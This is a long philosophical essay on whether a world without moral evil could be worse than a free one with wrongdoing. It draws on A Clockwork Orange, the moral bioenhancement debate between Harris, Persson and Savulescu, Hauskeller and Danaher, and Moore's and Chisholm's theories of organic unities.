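# Can a world without moral evil be worse than one with wrongdoing? The value of freedom and the case for making agents good

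## The question, the novel behind it and the terms it needs

The question is whether a world in which nobody does wrong can be worse than one in which some people do. Some philosophers say it can, provided the people in the first world had no choice about how they behaved and the people in the second did.

Philosophers of religion have long used the idea to help explain why a good and all-powerful God would let people do wrong. On this view, freedom is so valuable that God tolerates the wrongs. More recently, the idea has entered the bioethics debate on *moral enhancement*, meaning interventions intended to make someone morally better. In their encyclopedia entry *Moral enhancement*, Lisa Forsberg and Thomas Douglas say the usual examples are drugs that would reduce aggression, suppress implicit racial bias or increase empathy. Some critics of such drugs, including the philosopher Michael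 Hauskeller, think a world with moral freedom and occasional bad deeds is better than a world of good deeds without that freedom. Defenders reply that the drugs need not restrict freedom, or that other values sometimes outweigh it.

### Alex and the Ludovico technique

The best-known illustration comes from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Its narrator, Alex, is fifteen and leads a gang that beats, robs and rapes for pleasure. He murders an old woman during a robbery and goes to prison, where two years later he helps beat a new cellmate to death. The Minister of the Interior, who has no faith in punishment and may soon want the cells for political offenders, picks him for an experimental cure, the Ludovico technique.

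The treatment takes two weeks. After meals, a nurse injects Alex with a drug he thinks is vitamins. Attendants strap him into a chair, clip his eyelids open and show him films of beatings, rapes and wartime atrocities while the drug makes him ill. Before long he says he has learned that violence is wrong because everyone has a right to live without it. Dr Brodsky, who runs the treatment, laughs and says that people can see what is right and still do what is wrong. He wants Alex's body to react to violence as it would to a snake. By the end, the films make Alex sick even without the injections.

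Brodsky then shows off the result to an audience of officials. A man insults Alex, flicks his nose and stamps on his feet. Alex reaches for his razor, pictures the blood, and feels the nausea rise. Only kindness makes it stop, so he offers the man the razor as a present and then licks his boots. The prison chaplain protests that Alex has no real choice and that fear of pain drove him to act this way. The chaplain grants that Alex has stopped being a wrongdoer, but says he "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice". Brodsky answers that he is "not concerned with motive", only with cutting down crime.

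Before the treatment, the chaplain had asked Alex, "Does God want goodness or the choice of goodness?" He wondered whether a man who chooses the bad might in some way be better than a man who has the good imposed on him. The chaplain had been drinking and was worried about his career, and he left the question open. Burgess answered it in *The Clockwork Condition*, an essay of 1973, where he wrote that it is better to be "bad of one's own free will" than good "through scientific brainwashing". In a later introduction, *A Clockwork Orange Resucked*, he explained that the title refers to a human being who can only do good, or can only do evil, and who looks like a living fruit but is really a clockwork toy.

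The story is imperfect evidence for Burgess's answer, though. The treatment also ruins music for Alex, because one of the films had Beethoven on its soundtrack, and Burgess says in the essay that the state has gone too far here. The treatment leaves Alex defenceless, and he later attempts suicide. Readers may be recoiling from the cruelty, or from a government that wants to free up prison cells, rather than from the loss of choice itself. The treatment also doesn't change what Alex wants. When a young woman walks into the spotlight, his first thought is still of rape, and the sickness follows.

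### The freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris (2010) brought the chaplain's worry into the debate on enhancement in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He drew on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says of mankind: "I made him just and right, / Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." On Harris's reading, people have what they need to act well, and nothing forces them to. God could have made it impossible for them to fall, but only by denying them freedom.

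Harris argues that freedom lies between knowing the good and doing it. Without the freedom to do wrong, doing good is not a choice, and without choice there is no virtue. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes. He also makes the much stronger claim that the ability to stand is worthless without the freedom to fall, and he calls freedom at least as precious as life. One can accept the argument about virtue without accepting these stronger claims. Alex deserves no praise for handing over his razor, but the shopkeeper he would have attacked next still has good reason to be glad that he cannot use it.

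Harris supports making people better through upbringing, education, wide reading and anything that sharpens thinking in general, because he thinks prejudices such as racism usually rest on false beliefs that reasoning can correct. He distrusts direct tampering with emotions. He doubts that any drug could weaken a strong aversion to another race, which is a vice, without also weakening a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people we love, which is part of having a morality at all. He says he would welcome a drug precise enough to do this.

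### Why the question became practical

Harris was replying to a proposal in a debate that *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) traces to two 2008 papers in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Thomas Douglas argued in one that people may permissibly improve their own motives by biomedical means. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu went much further in the other.

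Persson and Savulescu (2011) restate their case in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings. People now live in huge societies with technology that can affect the whole planet and the distant future, but their sense of justice still largely favours their own group. Harming is also easier than helping, because a life depends on many conditions and the loss of just one can end it. Most people with a car could kill several others today by driving into a crowd, but very few will get the chance today to save as many. As science advances, more and more people will acquire the means to cause what they call Ultimate Harm, which is making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.

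They think moral education has improved people only a little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates. They therefore want research into drugs and genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In a passage Harris quotes from their 2008 paper, they add that such enhancements should be compulsory if they ever become safe and effective.

Harris calls the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them absurd. He points out that vaccines have saved millions, and that in December 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that the campaign against smallpox took ten years, whereas deliberately releasing the virus at the world's major airports could kill as many people far sooner. They add that a rescue like the one on the flight needs a threat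 that somebody else has to supply, and on this point they seem to be right.

Harris also raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that if a single malevolent person can cause a catastrophe, a treatment that only reduces malevolence does not remove the danger, even if everybody takes it. It also does nothing about stupidity or carelessness. Persson and Savulescu accept part of this, calling moral enhancement necessary but not sufficient and admitting that the techniques may arrive too late. Forsberg and Douglas report that Persson and Savulescu also point to harms such as climate change, which result from the ordinary failings of very many people and which a partial improvement would help to reduce. The proposal remains hypothetical, but it changes what is at stake in Milton's line, because one person's freedom to fall might now lead to everyone else's death.

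### Terms

*Moral evil* is wrongdoing by agents together with the harm it causes, as opposed to harm from nature. Persson and Savulescu use the example of English settlers who spread smallpox among American Indians by giving them infected blankets. That was moral evil, whereas a smallpox outbreak that nobody started is a natural harm. A world without moral evil could thus still have plagues and earthquakes.

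A thing has *intrinsic value* if it is good in itself, and *instrumental value* if it is good because of what it leads to. A visit to the dentist has only instrumental value, while happiness is the standard example of something with intrinsic value. Freedom might have either or both, and the two endings of Burgess's novel show the difference. In the final chapter, which the American edition left out, Alex is eighteen and free again, and he grows tired of violence and wants a family. If freedom matters because people like Alex can use it to reform, its value is instrumental, and nothing of value would be lost if a treatment produced the same reform without the crimes. Without that chapter, the book ends with Alex free, listening to Beethoven and picturing himself carving the face of the screaming world with his razor. Anyone who still prefers this Alex to the conditioned one, whatever he goes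 on to do, is treating his freedom as intrinsically valuable.

Philosophers test such preferences by comparing *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might have been. They usually compare them *other things equal*, meaning that the worlds differ only in the feature under study. This is difficult with freedom because if people are free to do wrong, some of them probably will, so a free world is likely to have more victims than an unfree one. A person may think freedom is good, other things equal, and still prefer the unfree world because it has fewer victims.

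Philosophers disagree about what counts as freedom. On the *libertarian* view of free will, which is unrelated to the political movement, a choice is free only if earlier events did not settle it. Alex was free only if, with exactly the same past and the same state of mind, he could have left the old woman alone. *Compatibilists* hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events did settle it, so long as it comes from the person's own reasons and wishes in the right way. On this view, a woman who returns a lost wallet because she cares about its owner acts freely, even if someone of her character was never going to keep it. Compatibilists can add that she could have kept it, which, on a reading that Persson and Savulescu (2016) set out in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, means only that she would have kept it if she had decided to. Compatibilists can therefore allow that a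 person is both free and certain to do right, which libertarians find much harder to accept. Defenders of the freedom to fall can be compatibilists too. Harris himself, as Persson and Savulescu quote him, thinks that some version of compatibilism is probably right.

The last distinction is between *moral conformity* and better motives. Moral conformity is behaving as morality requires, whatever the reason. A shop assistant who gives the right change only because the manager is watching conforms, but one who would be ashamed to cheat a customer also has a better motive. In the 85 publications that Specker and colleagues reviewed, authors disagree over whether changed behaviour is enough for moral enhancement. Douglas's 2008 definition requires that the person end up with morally better motives. Persson and Savulescu also want stronger moral motivation, so they do not count a device that only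 blocks wrong decisions, like the mind-reading computer they call the God Machine. By these standards, the Ludovico technique is not moral enhancement, because it leaves Alex's wishes unchanged. His case is therefore a stronger warning against securing conformity regardless of what is lost than against a drug that would make him care about the people he meets.

### Three questions that people run together

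The chaplain runs three questions together within a few sentences. He asks whether God wants goodness or the choice of goodness, which is a question about which world is better. He also asks whether the man who chooses the bad is better than the man who has the good imposed on him, which is a question about which agent is better. Finally, he feels that he ought to protest against the treatment. That raises the question of what anyone may do to bring the better world about, and here, what the state may do to a prisoner.

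Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Harris's remark that there is no virtue in doing what you must is about agents. Ranking worlds requires a further premise, that virtue, or the freedom it depends on, is worth the suffering that wrongdoing causes other people. Harris comes close to asserting this when he ranks freedom alongside life itself. Persson and Savulescu reject it for the worst crimes. They say that any good in the freedom to torture a child is vanishingly small compared with the harm to the child.

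Similarly, the choice that earns an agent more praise may not be the right one. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2024) discusses the objection that people who improve themselves with a drug have achieved less than people who do it by effort. Suppose that is true of a woman named Alison. Plausibly, nobody else should die or suffer mistreatment while she improves more slowly by effort, so the drug could be the right choice even if it earns her less credit.

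Even if one world is better than another, it does not follow that anyone may bring it about. A world in which every healthy adult had donated a kidney to a stranger who needed one might well be better than the actual world, but it would still be wrong to take kidneys by force. Forsberg and Douglas distinguish between developing a moral enhancement, taking it oneself and imposing it on others, and a person can approve of the first two and reject the third. Alex's case does not fit neatly into any of these categories. He signed a form agreeing to the treatment because it would get him out of prison in little more than a fortnight, but he had no idea what it involved. When he complains at the demonstration, an elderly man in the audience tells him that he made his choice and must live with the consequences. Forsberg and Douglas list it as an unsettled question whether consent is valid when the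 alternative is more time in prison.

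## Ranking worlds with and without the freedom to do wrong

In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2017) turns the chaplain's worry about Alex into a claim about whole worlds. He defends the view that a world without moral evil could be worse than one in which people are free to do evil and actually do it. He concedes that it is hard to see how this could be true, since anyone who thinks so seems to believe that the bad can sometimes be better than the good, which sounds like a contradiction.

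Hauskeller had named the puzzle the "Little Alex problem" in a 2013 article. In a passage from it that John Danaher (2016) quotes in the blog post *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, Hauskeller says the novel suggests that there is something bad, wrong or inhuman about forcing people into goodness, which he regards as fairly uncontroversial. The novel also suggests that goodness obtained by force is "somehow tainted and devaluated", which creates the paradox.

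### Four worlds

Hauskeller's 2013 article ranks four worlds, which Danaher lists from best to worst:

1. People are free to do wrong and choose to do right.
2. People are free to do wrong and sometimes do it.
3. People always do right and are not free to do wrong.
4. People are not free and do wrong.

If freedom and right conduct are both good, a world with both ranks first and a world with neither ranks last. The only real dispute is over the two worlds in between, a free one with some wrongdoing and an unfree one with none. Critics of moral enhancement who appeal to freedom have to rank the free one higher.

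To see what this commits them to, suppose that freedom adds 10 points to a world, however people use it, and that wrongdoing takes away 4 points if the wrongs are minor and 12 if they are grave.

| World | Total with minor wrongs | Total with grave wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| Free, always right | 10 | 10 |
| Free, sometimes wrong | 6 | −2 |
| Unfree, always right | 0 | 0 |
| Unfree, doing wrong | −4 | −12 |

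The top and bottom worlds keep their places however bad the wrongs are, but the middle worlds swap places once the wrongs outweigh the value of freedom. Their order therefore depends on what free people do when they "sometimes" do wrong. Danaher opens his post with a driver who gets out in a traffic jam and abuses the man in the car behind. If that were the worst thing free people ever did, it would be easy to prefer their world to an unfree one, but it is much harder if they also commit massacres. Hauskeller's 2017 paper expands the ranking to six levels, which, according to Danaher, separate doing good or bad sometimes from doing it always. This distinction helps, but "sometimes" still covers both the driver's abuse and the massacres.

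If the people in the bottom world are not responsible for anything they do, the harm they cause may not count as moral evil, any more than storm damage does. The bottom world would then contain no moral evil, yet almost anyone would rank it below a free world in which people tell a few lies. So if the question is taken literally, a world without moral evil can be worse than one with wrongdoing. It is harder to compare a free world that contains wrongdoing with one where people do each other no harm and could not have done any.

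According to Danaher, Hauskeller acknowledges in the later paper that no watertight argument supports his ranking in the difficult comparison, and that it depends on moral intuitions and the weighing of competing values. Danaher agrees.

Intuitions differ about whether the freedom to do wrong is worth having. In *On Descartes' "Discourse Touching the Method of Using One's Reason Rightly"* (1870), the biologist T. H. Huxley told an audience of young Christians that he would gladly become "a sort of clock", wound up every morning, if some great power would make him always think what is true and do what is right. More than ninety years later, Burgess used clockwork as an image of horror. Huxley cared only about the freedom to do right, and was ready to part with the freedom to do wrong "on the cheapest terms to any one who will take it of me".

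Huxley's willingness to accept the bargain does not quite amount to preferring the unfree world. The bargain also ensures that he is never mistaken, a large benefit unrelated to giving up wrongdoing. And it affects only Huxley, with his consent, so he could accept it and still object to imposing it on everybody. But he plainly did not feel he would lose anything precious.

Part of the disagreement may come from picturing different unfree worlds. In *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, Jonathan Pugh (2017) points out that the Ludovico technique stops Alex from carrying out violence after he has begun to form the intention. Pugh imagines a revised technique that would change Alex's emotions or motives so that he never decided on violence. If everyone received the original treatment, the world would be full of would-be attackers stopped by nausea, whereas under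 the revised treatment nobody would decide to attack. Hauskeller's four-level ranking puts both worlds at the same level, assuming that the revised treatment also removes freedom, but a reader could reasonably rank one below the free world with some wrongdoing and the other above it.

### What "the bad is better than the good" could mean

The phrase might compare acts, the people who perform them, or whole worlds, and it is a contradiction only on some of these readings.

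At Dr Brodsky's demonstration, Alex wants to slash the man who has insulted him but ends up licking the man's boots. Slashing him would not have been the morally better act. An act is wrong because it falls short of what morality requires, so it is contradictory to call a wrong act morally better than a right one in the same respect.

Hauskeller's remark about tainted goodness suggests a way to avoid the contradiction. Perhaps licking the boots was never really good, since the nausea produced it, and then nobody is ranking a bad act above a good one. But even if Alex deserves no credit for licking the boots and the act is worth nothing, it still ranks above slashing a man's face, which is worth less than nothing because it injures him. The slashing could rank higher only if the value of the freedom behind it outweighed the harm of the injury, and that would no longer be a claim about which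 deed is better.

The chaplain asked whether a man who chooses the bad is better than a man who has the good imposed on him, which compares agents rather than worlds. If "better" means having a better character, the answer is surely no. A man who chooses cruelty has a cruel character, and so does the treated Alex, whose wishes have not changed. If the treatment had made Alex kind, he would have the better character, however he came by it.

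People also use "better" to rank kinds of being. A dog with a toothache is a higher kind of thing than a stone, but that does not make the toothache good or mean that the dog is doing well. Similarly, someone can consistently hold that a free wrongdoer is a higher kind of being than a well-behaved automaton. It does not follow that the wrongdoer is a better person or less dangerous to others.

"The bad is better than the good" is not a contradiction if it compares whole worlds. It then means only that a world with something bad in it can be better overall than a world without it, which may still be false. A party with one rude guest can be better than an empty room, even though the party would be better without him. Likewise, a free world with some wrongdoing can be better than an unfree world with none if freedom adds more value than the wrongs take away.

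This reading also separates the value of being able to do wrong from any value in doing it. Hauskeller gives the highest rank to the world where free people always do right. If wrongdoing itself added value, a world where people sometimes used their freedom badly would rank higher. On his ranking, each wrong that free people refrain from makes the world better without reducing their freedom. Similarly, a husband may value his wife's staying more because she could leave, but that gives him no reason to hope she will.

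Defenders of the freedom to fall therefore have to explain why the ability to murder, or the wider freedom that includes it, is worth the harm murders do, though they need not say anything good about murder itself. The murderer and the victim are also usually different people. Someone who had to choose between the two middle worlds, without knowing whose life she would have, would want to know how many victims the free world had and what happened to them.

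### Choice and being human

Harris maintains that liberty should take priority when it conflicts with public well-being. Pugh says that this position, taken on its own, could look like making a fetish of liberty. Hauskeller gives a reason for valuing freedom so highly, which Pugh counts as an advantage over Harris. Hauskeller argues that morality depends on human beings seeing themselves as free and morally equal, and that they might stop doing so if some people could engineer how others think and feel. People engineered to behave well would become means to the end of morality, when they ought to be ends in themselves.

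This is an objection to control by other people rather than to the loss of free choice, since Pugh also reports that Hauskeller does not believe anyone has genuinely free choice. It therefore gives little reason to object to an unfree world that nobody engineered, where people happened to be incapable of doing wrong.

Burgess's chaplain gives a reason that would apply to that world as well. He tells Alex that a man who cannot choose ceases to be a man. If he is right, the unfree world has good conduct but no longer contains the human beings whom morality was supposed to serve. But "human" and "moral agent" do not mean the same thing. A newborn baby is human and cannot yet choose between right and wrong. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost that capacity and is still human. The angels of Christian tradition are not human, but some of them are supposed to have chosen to rebel. So even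 if a treatment did destroy a person's capacity for moral choice, it would not follow that the person had stopped being human. The chaplain could fairly reply that he means the sort of life that is characteristic of human adults. But calling that life "human" does not show that it is valuable, and he still has to explain why it is worth having despite the wrongdoing it allows.

A being without moral agency is amoral. Moral praise and blame do not apply to it, so it is neither a better nor a worse agent than a free wrongdoer. Similarly, a music box never plays a wrong note, but it is neither a better nor a worse musician than a clumsy violinist, because it is not a musician. So Brodsky cannot claim to have produced a better moral agent if he has produced something that is not a moral agent at all, and the chaplain cannot say that the wrongdoer is the better agent of the two. Ranking them requires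 another scale, such as the value of having agents in the world.

A further objection to that scale is that nobody is obliged to maximise the number of moral agents. If moral agency made the world better wherever it occurred, there would be a reason to produce as many agents as possible, and couples who decided against having children would be passing up a chance to improve the world. Few people think such couples do wrong. The objection is strong against anyone who derives a duty from the value of agency, but weaker against the ranking itself, since one can think a world with more agents is better and deny that anyone must bring it about. It also does not cover taking agency away from somebody who already has it, which is very different from declining to create an agent. Alex existed before the treatment and could lose something by it.

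One way to fill the gap is to say that moral agency is good for the agent who has it, as sight is good for a person who can see. Nobody has to produce as many pairs of eyes as possible, but blinding someone seriously harms them. On this view, the unfree world is bad because its inhabitants are worse off than they would have been with their agency intact, whether or not they still count as human.

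Pugh's reading of Harris develops this idea by drawing on Aristotle, for whom the highest human good, *eudaimonia* or flourishing, consists in exercising virtue and not merely having a virtuous character. If virtue requires the freedom to fall, as Harris believes, then nobody can flourish without that freedom, including people who would never want to hurt anyone. This account would also answer Hauskeller's complaint, reported by Pugh, that Harris's claim about the importance of virtue is convincing only to people who believe in God. A secular Aristotelian can reply that virtuous people benefit from their virtue by living the best kind of human life.

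Pugh nevertheless sees two difficulties here. First, for Aristotle, acting virtuously may require friends, wealth and other goods that a wrongdoer can take away, and good health may be part of flourishing too. Preventing serious wrongs may therefore protect more flourishing than it destroys. Second, many people do not share this idea of a good life. If they think a life goes well only through pleasure, or only through getting what one wants, they will probably judge that preventing serious harm does people more good than keeping the freedom to fall.

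Danaher doubts that there has to be any loss. He is not convinced that a person who chooses moral enhancement, and comes to want very much to do good, has an inferior life. Huxley would presumably have agreed. But neither is describing someone like Alex after his treatment, who wants one thing and has to do another. Alex's loss is easy to see even without a theory of flourishing.

If agency is good for the agent, the middle of the ranking is easier to think about, because both the benefits and the harms belong to people. Everyone in the free world benefits from having agency, but some suffer because of how others use it. Murder victims lose their own agency, so it would be hard to defend the free world out of respect for agency while ignoring how many agents die in it. Hauskeller may still be right about a world of minor wrongs, but the case for the free world gets weaker as the wrongs get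 worse, and appealing to human nature does not change that.

### From the ranking to an objection

Critics of moral enhancement want more than a ranking. They want it to count against actual or proposed treatments. Danaher reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. All things considered, it is morally better to have the freedom to do bad, and actually to act on it, than to be forced to do good.
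2. Moral neuroenhancement, meaning moral enhancement by intervening in the brain, takes away the freedom to do bad.
3. So there is a sense in which neuroenhancement is a morally worse way to make people behave as they should.

Danaher admits that this argument is "far from being logically watertight". Its first premise compares freedom that people sometimes misuse with good behaviour that somebody has forced on them. Its conclusion compares ways of securing good behaviour, so it must assume some alternative to force, such as moral education. If education secured the same behaviour and left people free, it would certainly be the better way. But that follows from ranking a free and good world above an unfree and good one, which hardly anyone disputes, and doesn't depend on the controversial first premise. If education did not secure the same behaviour, it would not be a rival way of ensuring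 conformity.

The argument also shifts from force to loss of freedom. The first premise is about people who are forced to do good, while the second is only that enhancement takes a freedom away. A person can give up a freedom willingly, as in Danaher's example of Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. Hauskeller, as Danaher quotes him, compares voluntary enhancement to signing oneself into slavery, so he would object even when people choose it. But he would need that further argument, because the first premise does not cover people who choose the treatment.

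The phrase "all things considered" makes the first premise a very strong claim, since the victims' suffering is one of the things to consider. Danaher asks whether a world in which a remorseless serial killer freely tortures and rapes children is better than one in which he is forced to behave. Danaher thinks this very unlikely, and Persson and Savulescu take much the same view of the freedom to torture a child.

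The example refutes the premise if the premise covers every person on every occasion. It is a weaker objection to Hauskeller's ranking, because everyone except the killer is free in both of the worlds Danaher describes. One can think it right to stop this man by almost any means and still think that a world in which nobody could choose would be worse than the actual one. For the same reason, the ranking gives critics of enhancement only limited support. Even if a wholly unfree world would be worse than a free one with some wrongdoing, treating a single killer would take only one freedom from one man. Danaher accordingly suggests that defenders of enhancement could restrict it to high-stakes cases, if it can be applied that selectively, and adds that sufficiently high stakes might justify a wider use.

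A tighter version of the argument would have three premises: freedom outweighs wrongdoing up to a certain amount, a particular treatment would remove this freedom, and the wrongs it would prevent fall below that amount. If the treatment brings no other benefits, it would then make the world worse. The added premise about the amount of wrongdoing is partly factual, and it could be true of a drug against road rage but false of one that prevented mass murder.

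In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, Danaher (2018) rejects both premises of Hauskeller's argument. He gives reasons to think that enhancement need not undermine moral freedom, and he argues that this freedom is not good in itself but more likely makes good things better and bad things worse.

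## How freedom could change the value of good and bad deeds

Danaher's view is one of several about what freedom adds to a world, and how plausible Hauskeller's ranking is depends on which is right. Freedom might instead have the same value however people use it, or a wrongdoer's freedom might have no value. People who hold any of these views can agree that it is best if free people always do right, and their judgments differ only when someone does wrong.

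### Freedom as a fixed good

The simplest view is that freedom adds the same amount to any world that has it. Let g be the good that people do in a free world, b the harm they do, and g* the good that people do in an unfree world where nobody does wrong. If freedom adds a fixed amount f, the free world is better when

g − b + f > g*

The letters only illustrate what each view implies, since nobody can measure these quantities. Suppose that people in the unfree world do 100 units of good, while free people do 60 units of good and 40 of harm, for a net of 20. The free world is then better only if freedom itself is worth more than 80 units. Someone who values freedom highly enough can say that it is, and can assign freedom a higher value still if people behave worse.

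The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne says that having a free choice is a great good for the person who has it, "even if it is incorrectly used". Triablogue's *Free Will, Evil, and Divine Providence* (2010) reproduces parts of a 2005 chapter in which the philosopher Derk Pereboom quotes him. Swinburne thinks the good is greater if the options run from the very good to the very wrong and the person feels the pull of both, and greater still if the person succeeds in doing what they intended. The value of freedom therefore varies between choices, but it doesn't fall when somebody chooses badly. Swinburne applies this even to the Atlantic slave trade. By allowing it, he says, God gave slavers the choice whether to enslave people, plantation owners the choice whether to buy them, and politicians the choice whether to campaign for abolition.

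Pereboom thinks Swinburne's view of the value of freedom conflicts with how people reason about terrible wrongs. If slave traders come to take your children and you consider fighting them, nobody expects you to weigh the value of the traders' freedom. On Swinburne's view, twenty traders would put ten times as much of this value at stake as two would, so you would have that much more reason not to resist. You would also have less reason to injure an attacker who was acting freely than one whose mental illness had made him incapable of free decisions. Pereboom's *The Problem of Evil* uses the example of a Soviet village that decides to resist an SS unit. The villagers would not have considered the value of the soldiers' successful free actions.

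These examples count against Swinburne because he values success as well as choice. Someone who values only the capacity to choose could reply that the traders have already chosen by the time they reach the door. Fighting them off stops them from succeeding but doesn't reduce their capacity to choose, so it doesn't matter how many there are.

But if all the value lies in choosing, there is no reason to let wicked choices succeed. In *Evil for freedom's sake?*, Lewis (1993) imagines God putting Stalin in a "playpen" where, unknown to Stalin, nothing he did would cause harm. Stalin could still have chosen between right and wrong. Lewis suggests that to explain why God did not do this, one has to say that Stalin's freedom would have been much less significant if little had depended on it. This returns to Swinburne's view that success matters, so Pereboom's examples apply again.

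### Does a wrongdoer's freedom count at all?

Lewis then asks why people should not imitate God and leave victims to their fate, so that evildoers' freedom stays significant. He offers two answers. People have to think about how they use their own freedom, and a would-be killer still has a great deal in his power when others try to stop him, because human protection often fails. Lewis thinks both answers succeed, but he can't explain why an evildoer's freedom is "a weightless consideration for us, not merely an outweighed consideration".

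When a firefighter breaks a window to rescue a child, the damage is outweighed but still bad, and she would have used an open door if there had been one. When someone fights off a slave trader, nobody feels that the loss of the trader's successful free action is bad in this way.

Stephen Maitzen applies the idea to the value of the deed itself. His example in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism* (2009) is Charles Rothenberg, who lost a custody dispute with his former wife in 1983, kidnapped their six-year-old son, and set him on fire while he slept. The boy survived with third-degree burns over ninety per cent of his body. Maitzen says that, by the standards of ordinary morality, Rothenberg's acting freely had no positive value. Danaher makes a similar point in his 2016 blog post *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, where he says that if a man savagely murdered ten people, we wouldn't think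 that acting freely made what he did even slightly good.

This claim differs from Lewis's and does not follow from it. Lewis was asking what should influence someone who is deciding whether to intervene, and something can be good even if it shouldn't influence that decision. A police officer who stops a man stealing two bicycles for his children shouldn't weigh how much the children would have enjoyed them, although their enjoyment would have been good. Similarly, a slave trader's freedom might be worth something even though his victims have no reason to think about it. Maitzen also points out that nobody would excuse a bystander who let a child be tortured to avoid restricting the torturer's freedom, but this too is about what the bystander should do.

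The claim that a wrongdoer's freedom has no value rests on judgments about cases like Rothenberg's. Danaher concedes that an appeal to such judgments "isn't much of an argument", and that defenders of freedom can appeal to judgments of their own. People tend to give someone credit for doing a good deed freely. Danaher calls the result a "curious asymmetry", since freedom seems to have value in a good deed but not in a bad one.

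Hauskeller's ranking could still hold despite this asymmetry. Even if freedom adds nothing to what Rothenberg did to his son, it may add something to what everyone else does, and to the decent things Rothenberg himself did on other days. A defender of the free world would then have to show that the value freedom adds to good deeds is enough on its own to outweigh the wrongs.

### Freedom as part of a whole

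If freedom adds value to a gift but not to a murder, the value it adds depends on the act. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that many values work this way. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he states a principle of organic unities, according to which the intrinsic value of a whole is neither equal nor proportional to the sum of the values of its parts.

In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful. Moore's first example was the consciousness of beauty. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is worth far more than the two added together.

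Malicious pleasure is a closer parallel to freedom in a wicked deed. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, so if we simply add them up, enjoying another person's suffering makes things better. Nearly everyone thinks it makes things no better, and probably worse. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* distinguishes three possibilities. When John is pleased at Mary's pain, his pleasure might be less good than usual (mitigation), not good at all (nullification), or positively evil (inversion).

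The same possibilities apply to a murderer's freedom. If the wickedness of the murder only mitigates the value of that freedom, a free murder is still slightly better than an unfree killing, which is close to Swinburne's position. If it nullifies the value, freedom makes the murder no better, which is the position of Maitzen and of Danaher in 2016. If it inverts the value, freedom makes the murder worse. Moore's principle is compatible with all three. It shows that we can't assume freedom keeps its value everywhere, but we still need examples to work out how that value changes.

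Not everyone accepts Moore's principle. Heathwood reports that Immanuel Kant thought happiness was good only in a person with a good will. On this view, malicious pleasure has no good part. Someone could likewise say that freedom is good only when people use it well. Heathwood also describes a reply that merely being pleased has no value, and that only a state that includes what the person is pleased about, such as being pleased at a friend's recovery, has value.

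In the same way, acting freely might be neither good nor bad in itself, even if giving freely is very good and killing freely is very bad. The worlds might still rank in the same order. But a critic of moral enhancement could no longer argue that taking away freedom always takes away something good, because freedom alone would have no value. Noah Lemos defends Moore's principle in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil*. He considers the objections that the principle is incoherent, that it leads to conflicting evaluations and that the standard examples do not support it, and finds none of them a good reason to give it up.

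The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm used organic wholes to distinguish two ways in which a whole can be good despite containing something bad. In the first, a separate good outweighs the evil or, in his words, "balances it off". A holiday with a day of toothache can be good, but it would have been better without the toothache. In the second, the whole *defeats* the evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* gives the example of someone who feels pain at what he takes to be his own bad behaviour. The pain is bad, but because it is a fitting response, the state of being pained by one's own bad behaviour may be less bad than the pain alone. It may even be good, although it contains no separate pleasure to make up for the pain.

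Chisholm's formal definitions of defeat, which Lemos (2010) quotes in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, do not use sums of values. A whole defeats some of the goodness of a good part if that part is better than the whole, provided that any bad part worse than the whole lies inside the good part. This condition excludes cases in which the whole is worse than the good part only because it also contains a separate evil. The definition of defeated badness swaps good with bad and better with worse.

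If a free world could defeat the badness of its murders, the murders would contribute to its value, and it would be a mistake to wish that they had not happened. Hauskeller's ranking doesn't imply this, because he puts the world where free people always do right at the top. On his view, the murders in a free world are like the toothache on the holiday, and the value of freedom at most outweighs them. A murderer's remorse isn't an exception, because it defeats the badness of his pain at what he did but not the badness of the victim's death.

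Even if an evil is defeated, the people who suffered it might not benefit. This is why the philosopher Marilyn Adams, whose account Pereboom summarises, wants God to defeat horrendous evils within each victim's own life as well as in the world as a whole. She suggests that God could do so by sharing in human suffering, which would let victims see their own suffering as a point of contact with God. Chisholm himself rejected the free will defence because he thought an omnipotent God could have made a world in which people always freely chose the better course. He suggested instead that some evil is needed to enhance what is good and that the rest is defeated, but added that a wise defender of God would admit to not knowing whether this is so.

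### Two murderers and two donors

By 2018, in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, Danaher had moved beyond the asymmetry. He now called moral freedom an *axiological catalyst* (axiology is the theory of value) because he thought it probably has no value of its own and only magnifies the value of other things. Chisholm had allowed for something similar. According to *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, he attributed the value of some organic wholes to "enhancement or aggravation" rather than to defeat.

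Danaher supports the idea with two pairs of cases. One pair compares a man who freely murders ten people with a man who kills ten people without being free. Most people would say that the free murders are worse. Hardly anyone would say that they are better, but they would be if freedom were a fixed good, because the number of deaths is the same and only the first case includes freedom. If most people are right, a murderer's freedom does affect the value of the case, by making it worse.

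The pair of cases is good evidence against the simple view that freedom improves any situation it is added to, but weaker evidence that freedom makes the situation worse. If we learned that a brain tumour caused the second man's killings, we would stop blaming him, but just as many people would be dead or grieving. The free murderer is certainly the worse man, but that does not show that his world is worse.

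Someone who believes that freedom is a fixed good can also reply that the first case contains the murderer's guilt as well as his freedom, and that his guilt may outweigh the value of his freedom. Freedom would then always add value, even though the free murders are worse overall. Comparing the two killers can't rule this out, because nobody can be guilty of a murder without having been free.

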